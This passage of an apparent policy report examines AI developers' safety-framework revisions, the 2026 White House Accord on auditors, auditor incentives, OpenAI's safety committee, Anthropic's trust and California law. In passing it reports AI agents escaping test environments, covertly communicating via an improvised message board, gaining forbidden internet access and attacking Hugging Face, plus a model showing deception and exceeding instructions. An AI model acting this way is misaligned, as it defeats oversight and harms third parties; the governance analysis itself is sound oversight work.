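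Zhu considers two explanations from the sociology of organisations. The first is that people who write a changelog record the changes they had in mind and overlook the rest, but then they should overlook strengthenings as often as weakenings. The second is that organisations show outsiders their favourable changes and say less about the others. The results fit the second explanation better, although Zhu does not infer any intent to hide changes. The staff who write changelogs may just be enthusiastic about their new measures.

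### How reliable the counts are

Zhu used Claude, Anthropic's own model, for the first round of coding. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and accepted the rest after spot-checking 45 rows and making one correction. Claude later coded everything three more times, and Zhu rechecked the 249 rows where at least one run differed from Zhu's codes.

The strict rate fell only slightly, from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% because Zhu had reclassified many silent changes as partly announced. The lenient rate is therefore quite sensitive to how vague a mention can be and still count as a partial announcement.

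Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty rows. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material and in which direction they went, but much less on whether the developer had announced them. Agreement on that question fell below the level usually required for even tentative conclusions. The models' strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%, so the broad finding holds. The gap between weakenings and strengthenings is the least secure of the main results, because it depends on the distinction between announced and partly announced changes, where most of the disagreement occurred.

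No human other than Zhu coded anything independently, and models from one family may share the same mistakes. Zhu has released the texts and codes, so others can repeat the work. There is also no comparison with other industries, so nobody knows whether 64% is unusually high for documents of this kind.

### Good and bad reasons to revise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found weakened commitments at the two companies that revised their frameworks during the study. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. It had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in some situations, but later said only that it "may" do so. The February text was a draft, however, which a company might reasonably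 rethink.

In its safety framework, Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils that could review its decisions with the phrase "appropriate governance function". It also changed a commitment that it "will" update its safety cases, the structured arguments that a model is safe enough, to a statement that it "may" update them if it considers this necessary. Finally, it allowed itself to consider how little risk its models add to the risk from competitors' models.

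None of this proves that either company became less careful. As Stelling and colleagues point out, a company may find that its original promise was badly designed, or may simplify its public text while making its internal procedures stricter. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR likewise expects developers to revise their policies as they learn more about the risks and improve their tests.

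Outsiders have difficulty judging changes to a safety framework because good and bad reasons for them often arise together. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, after its Astra model had come close to a critical threshold for cyber capabilities. A company in that position has better information about both whether its rules make sense and how burdensome they will be.

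Stelling and colleagues want developers to publish change logs that give reasons, and they cite Anthropic's version 3.0 as evidence that a company can explain a major revision openly. Anthropic did explain the largest change, but that explanation doesn't cover the other eighty-five changes in Zhu's count.

### A duty to list every change

California and the European Union both require developers to explain revisions, and California's requirement took effect in January 2026. In Zhu's sample, the strict rate of unannounced changes was 60% for the three revisions before that date and 67% for the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to conclude that the requirement failed, but it did not obviously help.

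Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. Microsoft could meet a duty to justify its changes by saying that it was aligning its review schedule with regulatory obligations, but under Zhu's proposal it would have to state that it had halved the minimum frequency of its reviews.

A developer would still be the first to decide which changes are material, and might leave out those it least wants to discuss. Outsiders could catch this more easily than they can now, because they could check the developer's list against the old and new versions. The list might also be long. Anthropic would have needed 86 entries for version 3.0, and few people would read them all, but a journalist or regulator would only need to find the important ones.

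A redline does not seem enough to satisfy the duty, although Zhu suggests it would do so automatically. The redline for version 3.1 contains 15 marked passages, six of them purely editorial, and Anthropic nowhere stated the direction of two of the five material changes. An automatic comparison can be even less informative. In September 2026, the monitoring service ConductAtlas (2026) reported two modified sentences on OpenAI's framework page, and both concerned links to featured articles. After a complete rewrite, a redline would mark almost everything. Readers therefore need the list to know where to look, as well as the redline to check that nothing is missing from it.

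### Keeping copies that the developer cannot change

A reader can compare two versions only if both survive and it is clear which is which. Zhu found nine files whose text developers had changed while keeping the same web address or version label. Most of the changes were trivial, such as correcting the spelling of a contributor's surname. Two were material, both in a single Meta file labelled version 1.1.

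Meta deleted a few words from its framework, narrowing the scope of the whole document so that it no longer covered models that only match the most capable existing ones. It also reworded the trigger for withholding a model, replacing "a catastrophic outcome" with "a threat scenario". More than one text was labelled version 1.1, so anyone checking whether Meta had complied with that version would first have to establish which text was in force on the day in question.

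A file hash makes such a replacement detectable. It is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file, and changing even one comma produces a different string. Zhu published a hash for every file in the collection, so if a developer later swaps a file, anyone can compute the new file's hash and see that it does not match. Finding out what the developer changed still requires a copy of the old file, and the hash does not prove that the old file came from the developer.

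An outside archive helps with both problems. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, saves dated copies of web pages and supplied fourteen of Zhu's files, including Meta's original text. But it saves pages only from time to time. xAI replaced one of its files after two days, and an archive that visited once a week could easily have missed the first version.

Developers can keep archives too. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of safety goals that the company has since completed or changed, but the company can take the page down. Anthropic's separate compliance framework, which deals with its legal duties, includes a changelog describing four versions. Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the first three from its portal, leaving no public text to check the changelog against.

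A copy filed with a regulator is harder to lose, and its date is harder to dispute. The European AI Office already receives each new version of the safety frameworks from developers that have signed the EU's code of practice, so it could calculate how often all of them make changes without saying so, and it would need no new powers to do this. The public would benefit only if the Office published the result or the copies.

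### What a record cannot do without an enforcer

xAI's honesty threshold shows how little a clear record can achieve without anyone to act on it. In its August 2025 framework, xAI ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that had lied 71.9% of the time. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports xAI's defence that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. The rule, the score and the release date were all public, but no outside body had the job of deciding whether the defence was any good. In June 2026 xAI replaced the numerical threshold with a general criterion for acceptable risk, and published no account of the revision.

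A better record would have made xAI's later change easier to notice, which might have embarrassed the company or given its customers a reason to complain.

Even an enforcer with a complete archive can hold a developer only to the rules in force at the time. Gallagher makes the related point that audits achieve little when the company has written rules that are easy to meet. If a developer may weaken a promise whenever it likes, it can do so days before releasing a model, and as long as it lists the change accurately, an auditor would have to report that it had complied.

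## The White House Accord: outside auditors without a penalty

Anyone can compare two versions of a safety framework, but checking whether a company's staff follow either one requires access to the company. Auditors are outsiders whom the company gives that access. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI), in which the company leaders promised to bring in auditors. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House has since listed as SpaceX.

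### What the companies agreed to do

The text of the accord fits on one page. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it describes four layers of control. First, internal controls monitor what a company's models can do and how they behave during training and deployment. These controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator makes a separate assessment. Fourth, an independent committee of the board hears from all of them and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

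Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed that their models had got out of test environments, which made the part about breaking into systems timely. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A board committee that hears directly from safety staff could help with this kind of failure, because executives would find it harder to keep a warning from the board.

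The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They said "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time, but the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). When reporters asked why tech leaders should be trusted to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people" (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).

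The accord is therefore a self-controlled safeguard. A company that ignores it might anger the president, which could be expensive for a business that needs government contracts and permits. But nobody has said in advance what would count as a breach or how the president would respond, so the threat is hard to predict, and the president could just as easily punish a company for something unrelated to safety.

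### The deadlines set in December

The accord set no dates. A White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took charge of the follow-up. It met the six companies on 3 December, and the White House then published what they had agreed. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls in place. The wording on the board is softer, since each company "will aim to" have its independent committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

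Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that, as of 6 December, the pledges were still voluntary and the auditors had no deadline for finishing their work. The order of the existing deadlines is also odd, because each company must hire its auditor a month before it needs any standards to audit against, and the board committee may review compliance before the auditor has any findings.

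Still, the dates are an improvement, because before December the companies had no deadlines. On 1 January a journalist can ask each company who its auditor is, and a company without an answer will have missed a deadline.

### What an auditor would need

Suppose that an auditor finds in March 2027 that one company's monitoring system missed a third of its training runs.

To find out how the company monitored its training, the auditor needs access to logs, internal test results and staff who can speak freely. An auditor who can only use the finished model, as a customer would, cannot learn this. The accord's four layers guarantee no particular access, so the auditor will see whatever the contract with the company allows.

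Someone must then decide whether the gap is a failure. An audit report is an attestation, a verifiable statement by a named party that a specified condition has been met, and it is only as useful as that condition. In the wording quoted by Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord*, the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. If it only meant to monitor its largest training runs, the auditor could truthfully report that everything was working. The standards that the companies plan to agree on might solve this problem, but the companies will write those as well.

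The accord's clearest provision is that the auditor reports problems to independent directors, who are less likely than the executives to have caused them. The accord does not require anyone outside the company to be told. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed the auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Anthropic's policy goes further than the accord on disclosure because outside reviewers of its Risk Reports publish their opinions.

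The board committee must then make sure the company fixes its monitoring. The committee has no deadline, and the company does not have to hold back any model in the meantime. It could release a model in April and fix the monitoring in September.

The company may also replace the auditor it chose. The accord neither protects the auditor from dismissal nor requires the company to explain a change. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society Policy Institute welcomed the pledge but objected that the companies wrote the principles and hire the auditor, as reported in Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026).

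### How the law protects financial auditors

Companies listed on American stock exchanges also pay their own auditors, but the law settles most of what the accord leaves open. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 makes a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor. A company that changes its auditor must report this to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, and disclose any recent disagreements with the previous one. The company does not write the accounting rules, and its executives break the law if they mislead the auditor. The auditor's opinion is public. An auditor who finds signs of serious illegality must tell the board, and if the board fails to act, the SEC must be told. The Act also created a public body to inspect audit firms.

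Congress passed these rules after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. AI auditors will begin work without the protections these rules gave financial auditors.

### What happens when the audited company pays

An auditor's temptation resembles that of the company deciding whether to break a rule. Let V be the future profit that the auditor expects from a client, and d the increase in the chance of losing that client if the auditor reports a failure. Let S be what the auditor would lose if someone exposed a false clean report, and p the chance of that happening. On money alone, the auditor reports honestly when

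d × V < p × S.

If the client is worth $20 million to the auditor and an adverse report raises the chance of dismissal by 50 percentage points, honesty costs the auditor $10 million on average. If exposure of a dishonest report would cost the auditor $50 million in lost business, it has a financial reason to be honest only when the chance of exposure, p, is above 20%. A confidential report to a board committee probably keeps p low, since few people ever see it.

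Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested changes to both sides of this inequality in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. Polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The auditors systematically reported levels just below the legal limit, although the true levels were typically higher. In an experiment with 473 factories, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to about half of them, paid these auditors a fixed fee from a common pool, and had other people repeat some of their measurements. In the second year they also paid the auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

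The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. AI is also a harder case, because Gujarat had numerical limits on emissions and a regulator that could shut a factory down, which gave the factories a reason to care what the auditors wrote.

Payment from a client does not always compromise an auditor's judgment, either. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) examined whether auditors who earned more from a struggling client in fees for non-audit work were less willing to warn that it might go out of business. They found no significant link, and suggested that the auditors had more to lose from lawsuits and damage to their reputations. But those auditors signed public opinions that investors relied on, and an auditor whose report goes only to the board has less to fear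 from these risks.

### The case for a voluntary accord

Supporters can point out that, if the companies keep to their dates, all six will have auditors about three months after signing. Congress has rarely regulated anything so quickly. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, defended the accord as better than an international agreement he does not expect to happen.

Another argument for letting the companies set their own standards rests on expertise. Trump said that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", which are complex. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that technological change had helped make the proposals in an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete. A detailed technical statute could also become obsolete, whereas the companies can revise their standards at their next meeting.

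The accord could also be a step toward a law. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, described a process in which the industry develops rules it can operate within, which might lead to some form of certification. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" but says it leaves other questions unanswered. Two of the signatories, Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, called it only a start.

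Critics reply that a company faces no penalty for ignoring the accord. "What other trillion-dollar industry marks its own homework?" asked Toby Walsh of the UNSW AI Institute in Sydney. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that self-regulation needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. Sacks answers that existing security laws punish negligent companies. OpenAI does face a class action under a California computer-crime law, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. But safety advocates point out that such laws apply only after the damage has happened.

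Speed is a good reason to hire auditors before Congress acts, but it does not explain why the companies left out measures they could have adopted just as quickly, without a statute or a treaty. They could have promised to publish the auditor's opinion or to appoint the auditor for a fixed term of several years. Each could also have deposited $100 million with a third party and agreed to forfeit the money if the company released a model with an unrepaired fault.

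### The bill that the Senate did not pass

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, offered a compulsory alternative on the day of the signing. His Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 would create an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers of frontier models would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

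A release date is a much clearer trigger than a judgement about whether controls are "operating as intended", and the companies would not control the board. But early access alone would not give the board a veto, so how far it could restrain a developer would depend on what it could do with a model that failed.

Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, objected. He said the bill gave too much power to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily while the United States is in a race with China.

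The senators never voted on the bill, so its failure does not show how many oppose mandatory reviews. Josh Hawley, another Republican, called the same day for compulsory testing of frontier models before release. Cruz said he was working with senators from both parties on a separate bill about catastrophic risks, but Everett and Gold reported that morning that bipartisan talks had stalled (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Two days later, Warner promised to keep pushing an AI safety bill (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, 2026).

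A bipartisan House proposal would keep private auditors but have the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation license them, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Developers would have to report any potential hazard the auditors discovered, and the penalty would be $1 million per violation. The proposal would answer several questions that the accord leaves open, but a single fine of that size is tiny beside the revenue from a major model.

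### Whether breaking the promise could count as deception

Even without a new law, a public promise may have legal force if it misleads people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, which it defines as statements or omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order, and a company that breaks the order can face large fines. In 2012 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that settlement.

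State attorneys general enforce similar laws, and California has sued OpenAI over allegedly deceptive safety statements. Investors can also sue over false statements that affected the value of their shares. This gives companies preparing to go public, as Anthropic was in September 2026, another reason to be careful about what they claim.

These laws punish false statements more readily than broken promises. If a company announces in February 2027 that an independent auditor has confirmed its controls, and no auditor has, it has made a false statement of fact. If it instead announces that it will no longer hire an auditor, it has probably deceived nobody, unless it never meant to keep its promise. Vague language is even safer for the company, because courts often dismiss words such as "robust" as boasting that no reasonable person would rely on.

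Somebody also has to bring the case. Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, but Duball noticed that he left out the FTC. The more often prosecutors and investors win such cases, the more reason a company's lawyers have to replace "will" with "will aim to", wording the White House has already used for the board meetings in January.

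## Boards and trusts with power over AI companies: OpenAI and Anthropic

In the White House Accord, the six companies promised board committees that would hear from auditors and check that the problems auditors find are fixed. OpenAI already has a much more powerful committee, which can stop the company from releasing a model. At Anthropic, trustees with no financial stake in the company choose most of the directors. Both arrangements give legal authority to people who don't run the business, but such authority can be hard to use, as OpenAI's directors found in November 2023.

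### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. It later set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, but the nonprofit's board kept control and the investors had no vote. On 17 November 2023 the board exercised its legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

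Altman was back within five days. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire him and any colleagues who followed, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to go. Many of them had money at stake, since a planned share sale valued the company at about $86 billion. If the directors had held firm, they would have controlled a company with hardly any staff. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had voted for the dismissal, signed the letter too. Of the four directors who had voted Altman out, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat. Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces OpenAI's effort to restructure itself to this dispute.

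Employees and investors had no formal say over who ran OpenAI, but the board depended on their work and money. Dismissing a popular chief executive put both at risk. Employees have much less reason to revolt over a two-week delay to one model, so the narrower power to delay a model may be easier to use. But employees and investors could apply the same pressure again if a long delay threatened something as valuable as a stock-market listing, which OpenAI plans for 2027 or sooner.

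### What OpenAI agreed with two states

OpenAI first proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The company needed to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it holds charitable assets. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Her review took a year. In September 2025, after the deaths of several young people who had used ChatGPT, she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, warned that safety "will be required and enforced by our respective offices", according to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025).

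In October 2025 both officials agreed not to object to a revised plan. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. The Foundation owned only 26% of the company when the deal closed, but special shares give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. On safety and security issues, those directors may consider only the mission, not the stockholders' profits.

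Under a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the OpenAI Foundation, not of the company. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models", even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. OpenAI also agreed that the Foundation and the company would sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

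The committee can therefore act on its own judgement, without waiting for a model to fail a test. But no test result obliges it to act, so it can do nothing without breaking a rule.

### Who sits on the committee and what they know

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, also lists D'Angelo and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who ran the National Security Agency, as members. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, who led research at OpenAI until 2021 on aligning AI with human interests and later worked on evaluating AI models for the US government. He remains a government adviser but will recuse himself from all model evaluations and from anything related to OpenAI. He was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust.

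The Foundation's board gave the committee its authority in a unanimous resolution in September 2024 and decides who sits on it. Shortly before Christiano joined, all ten of the board's directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of critics of the restructuring, found that six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo, for instance, runs Quora, a major OpenAI customer. So most of the people who could replace the committee's members are also responsible for the company's success.

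The Foundation has its own financial interest because its stake in the company is worth about $200 billion. If a long halt reduced the company's value by 5%, the Foundation would lose about $10 billion that it might have spent on medical research. The agreed terms forbid the committee from weighing any interest except the mission, but outsiders cannot easily check what its members considered.

OpenAI had until late October 2026 to add a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board. Christiano will attend the company's board meetings without a vote, which satisfies Delaware's version of this term. California's version calls for a "current" Foundation director, which, read literally, means someone already on the board in 2025. Bonta seems unlikely to object to a newcomer with fewer ties to the company.

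Kolter can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, plus any other information they get about safety. Managers therefore cannot brief the board and leave him out, but he may not hear about a problem that nobody has reported to the board. The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have staff to investigate for them. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026. In May, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization".

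The committee cannot itself dismiss the chief executive or the company's directors. It is also unclear whether it can stop a training run or an internal test. Its remit covers model development, but the only drastic measure named in the memorandum is halting a release. In July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The contract between the Foundation and the company might settle how far the approval right extends, but OpenAI has not published it.

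### Delays the committee has asked for

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that when the two states approved the restructuring, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor quoted by LAist, thought the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for the safety committee.

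Kolter's testimony in the Musk trial gave some evidence for Bartlett's view. He said the committee had "sort of formally requested a delay of models" twice, and that its requests for more data had held up other releases. He also said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain found this encouraging but noted how little is public about when and why the committee used its power. The lack of resistance is hard to interpret without those details. The company may respect the committee's authority, or the committee may have asked only for delays that had little effect on the company.

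According to OpenAI (2026), the committee oversaw the company's review after the Hugging Face attack and received regular briefings on new security controls that slowed research. No public document shows that the committee ordered anything. OpenAI paused some training and kept its largest planned run on hold, but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) presents these as the company's own decisions.

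In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Cancelling the release was probably expensive, so it is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes hold back a model. It is only weak evidence of the committee's power, because the committee may have insisted on the decision or merely heard about it.

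Christiano is unusually outspoken for a director. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He wanted the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November he said of the leading companies' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now", and gave the estimate in the title. His statements do not bind the committee, and outsiders can't easily verify its conduct because so few of its decisions are public.

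### How the agreement changed the committee's standing

Before October 2025, the committee's power rested on a resolution that the board could have repealed quickly and without telling anyone. OpenAI must now send California's attorney general the contract that contains the approval right, and any material amendment to it. The Foundation must also give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. The memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing, and a court in San Francisco settles disputes. The attorney general therefore has a lasting record of the committee's power and can go to court to defend it.

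If the Foundation's board decided to make the committee purely advisory, it would have to tell the attorney general first, although the memorandum sets no minimum notice period. (It requires 21 days for some other changes, such as a new mission for the company.) The attorney general could sue, because OpenAI agreed that the committee "will continue to have" the authority to halt releases. OpenAI might reply that a duty to give notice of changes implies that changes are allowed. No court has yet ruled on which reading is correct.

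The memorandum sets no fine for a breach. A judge could order OpenAI to restore the committee's power, and OpenAI would risk contempt of court if it refused. State attorneys general can generally also sue the directors of a charity who betray its purpose. Bonta's promise not to object to the restructuring depended on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information, so a serious deception might let him challenge the whole deal. But a court would probably hesitate to undo it after investors put in another $122 billion in March 2026.

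The attorney general can protect the safety committee's existence more easily than make it do its job. No clause requires the committee to report when it demands a delay or when the company refuses one. The memorandum provides for regular meetings with the company's senior staff and with a different committee of the Foundation. If the safety committee approves a dangerous model by mistake, OpenAI may not have broken any term. The attorney general would have to show something worse, such as directors putting profit before the mission, and minutes rarely record such a motive.

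The attorney general can also agree to relax the terms, as any party to a contract can. Both states elect their attorneys general, and a successor may care less about AI or more about keeping OpenAI's headquarters in California, which is the first commitment in the memorandum.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but no nonprofit controls it. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Anthropic says the Trust's arrangements insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. The Trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove some of the directors. The number it can elect grew over time and as Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic says Trust-appointed directors became a majority when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive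 of the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

The trustees elect their own successors, so Anthropic's managers cannot fill the Trust with allies. But the managers can hire a trustee, and a trustee who hopes for a job at the company has a reason not to annoy them, even without owning shares. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined the Trust in January 2026 and later stepped down to work for Anthropic, as the company announced. Nothing suggests that he acted improperly.

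Stockholders can take away the Trust's powers if enough of them agree. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes several ways to amend the arrangement. Most need the trustees' consent, but a supermajority of stockholders can act without it, as "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees. The required majority grows over time, on the theory that commitment matters more as the technology becomes more powerful. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Longterm Wiki, 2026), one route required 75% of the voting power until November 2025, not counting the Trust's own shares.

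With a 75% threshold, anyone holding slightly more than a quarter of the votes could have blocked the Trust's abolition. The Trust's safety therefore depends on who owns the voting shares. Anthropic has reportedly prepared to give its founders shares with extra votes before it goes public. The extra votes could make it harder for outside investors to abolish the Trust against the founders' wishes, but easier for the founders to abolish it with some investors' help.

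Attorneys general Bonta and Jennings negotiated terms to protect OpenAI's committee, but no attorney general has done the same for Anthropic's Trust. OpenAI's case was unusual because the company grew out of a charity, which state officials already had a duty to supervise. Anthropic would have to find another public body willing to sign such an agreement, or ask legislators to create one.

### Choosing directors and stopping a release

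The Trust selects directors and, according to Anthropic, also advises the board and the company's leaders. Some Risk Reports also require the Trust's approval, but it has no general power to halt a release.

Suppose Anthropic's managers plan to release a model on Friday, and on Monday the trustees conclude that it is dangerous. The trustees can try to persuade the directors. If that fails, they can replace the directors they elected, but the new directors would have to understand the dispute, hold a meeting and overrule the chief executive. By then customers might have been using the model for weeks. Directors may also disagree with the trustees in good faith, because they are supposed to use their own judgement and the law requires them to balance the public benefit against the stockholders' financial interests.

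The Trust can lose much of its control at this extra step. Suppose it chose four of a board's seven directors, and the other three oppose a delay. All four must then vote for it. If each has an 80% chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance of a delay is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If the five trustees could instead order a delay themselves by majority vote, and each had the same 80% chance of supporting it, the chance would be about 94%. Real directors influence one another, so the gap could be much smaller, but the trustees would still rely on other people to act for them.

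In other respects, the power to choose directors is greater than a veto. A committee that can only block releases has to oppose the same managers over each new model, whereas a new board majority can replace the chief executive or change what the company builds. The power to choose directors therefore suits a disagreement that develops over months. But dismissing a chief executive is the step employees and investors would have the most reason to resist, as they did at OpenAI.

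### Whether insiders know enough, and whether they will act

One argument for relying on internal bodies is that only insiders have enough information to act in time. For example, the public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra's deceptive behaviour only after OpenAI had decided not to release the model. A regulator with no access to the model could not have stopped a release.

But the Hugging Face attack complicates this argument. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and gaining forbidden access to the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was, and the company resumed its tests. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents. The team and the leaders were all insiders, but the company had no reliable way to pass the warning between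 them. Outsiders can also learn a great deal if a company gives them access, as OpenAI did when it asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour.

How quickly someone must act also matters. After the attack, OpenAI told staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A committee of part-time directors could hardly meet that quickly. It is better suited to deciding on releases, which companies plan well in advance.

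Sutskever worked at OpenAI and still voted to dismiss its chief executive, which counters a common objection to internal bodies, that people who depend on a company will not act against it. But he changed sides within days, when it looked as if the company might collapse. Kolter has a university post, and Christiano had a career outside OpenAI before he joined its board, so losing a committee seat would probably harm either of them less than losing a job would harm an employee. This independence makes it easier for a director to object, but it doesn't provide the staff or information needed to know when to object.

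The two delays that Kolter described would be the best test of whether the committee will act against the company's interests, if more were known about them. A two-month delay to a flagship product would be much stronger evidence than a week's delay to a minor model. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to include details of when and how the committee used its power.

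## California's AI safety law and the state's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can defend OpenAI's safety committee because OpenAI signed an agreement with his office in 2025. SB 53, a state law that took effect in January 2026, also gives him some power over large AI developers that have no such agreement. It requires each developer to publish a safety framework and follow it.

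Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stronger bill, SB 1047. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company, and state officials concluded that SB 53 had not required OpenAI to report it. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), Wiener thinks the state should have kept SB 1047. When Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack in November, he relied on much older laws about unfair business practices and public nuisances.

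### How a company's own policy becomes a legal duty

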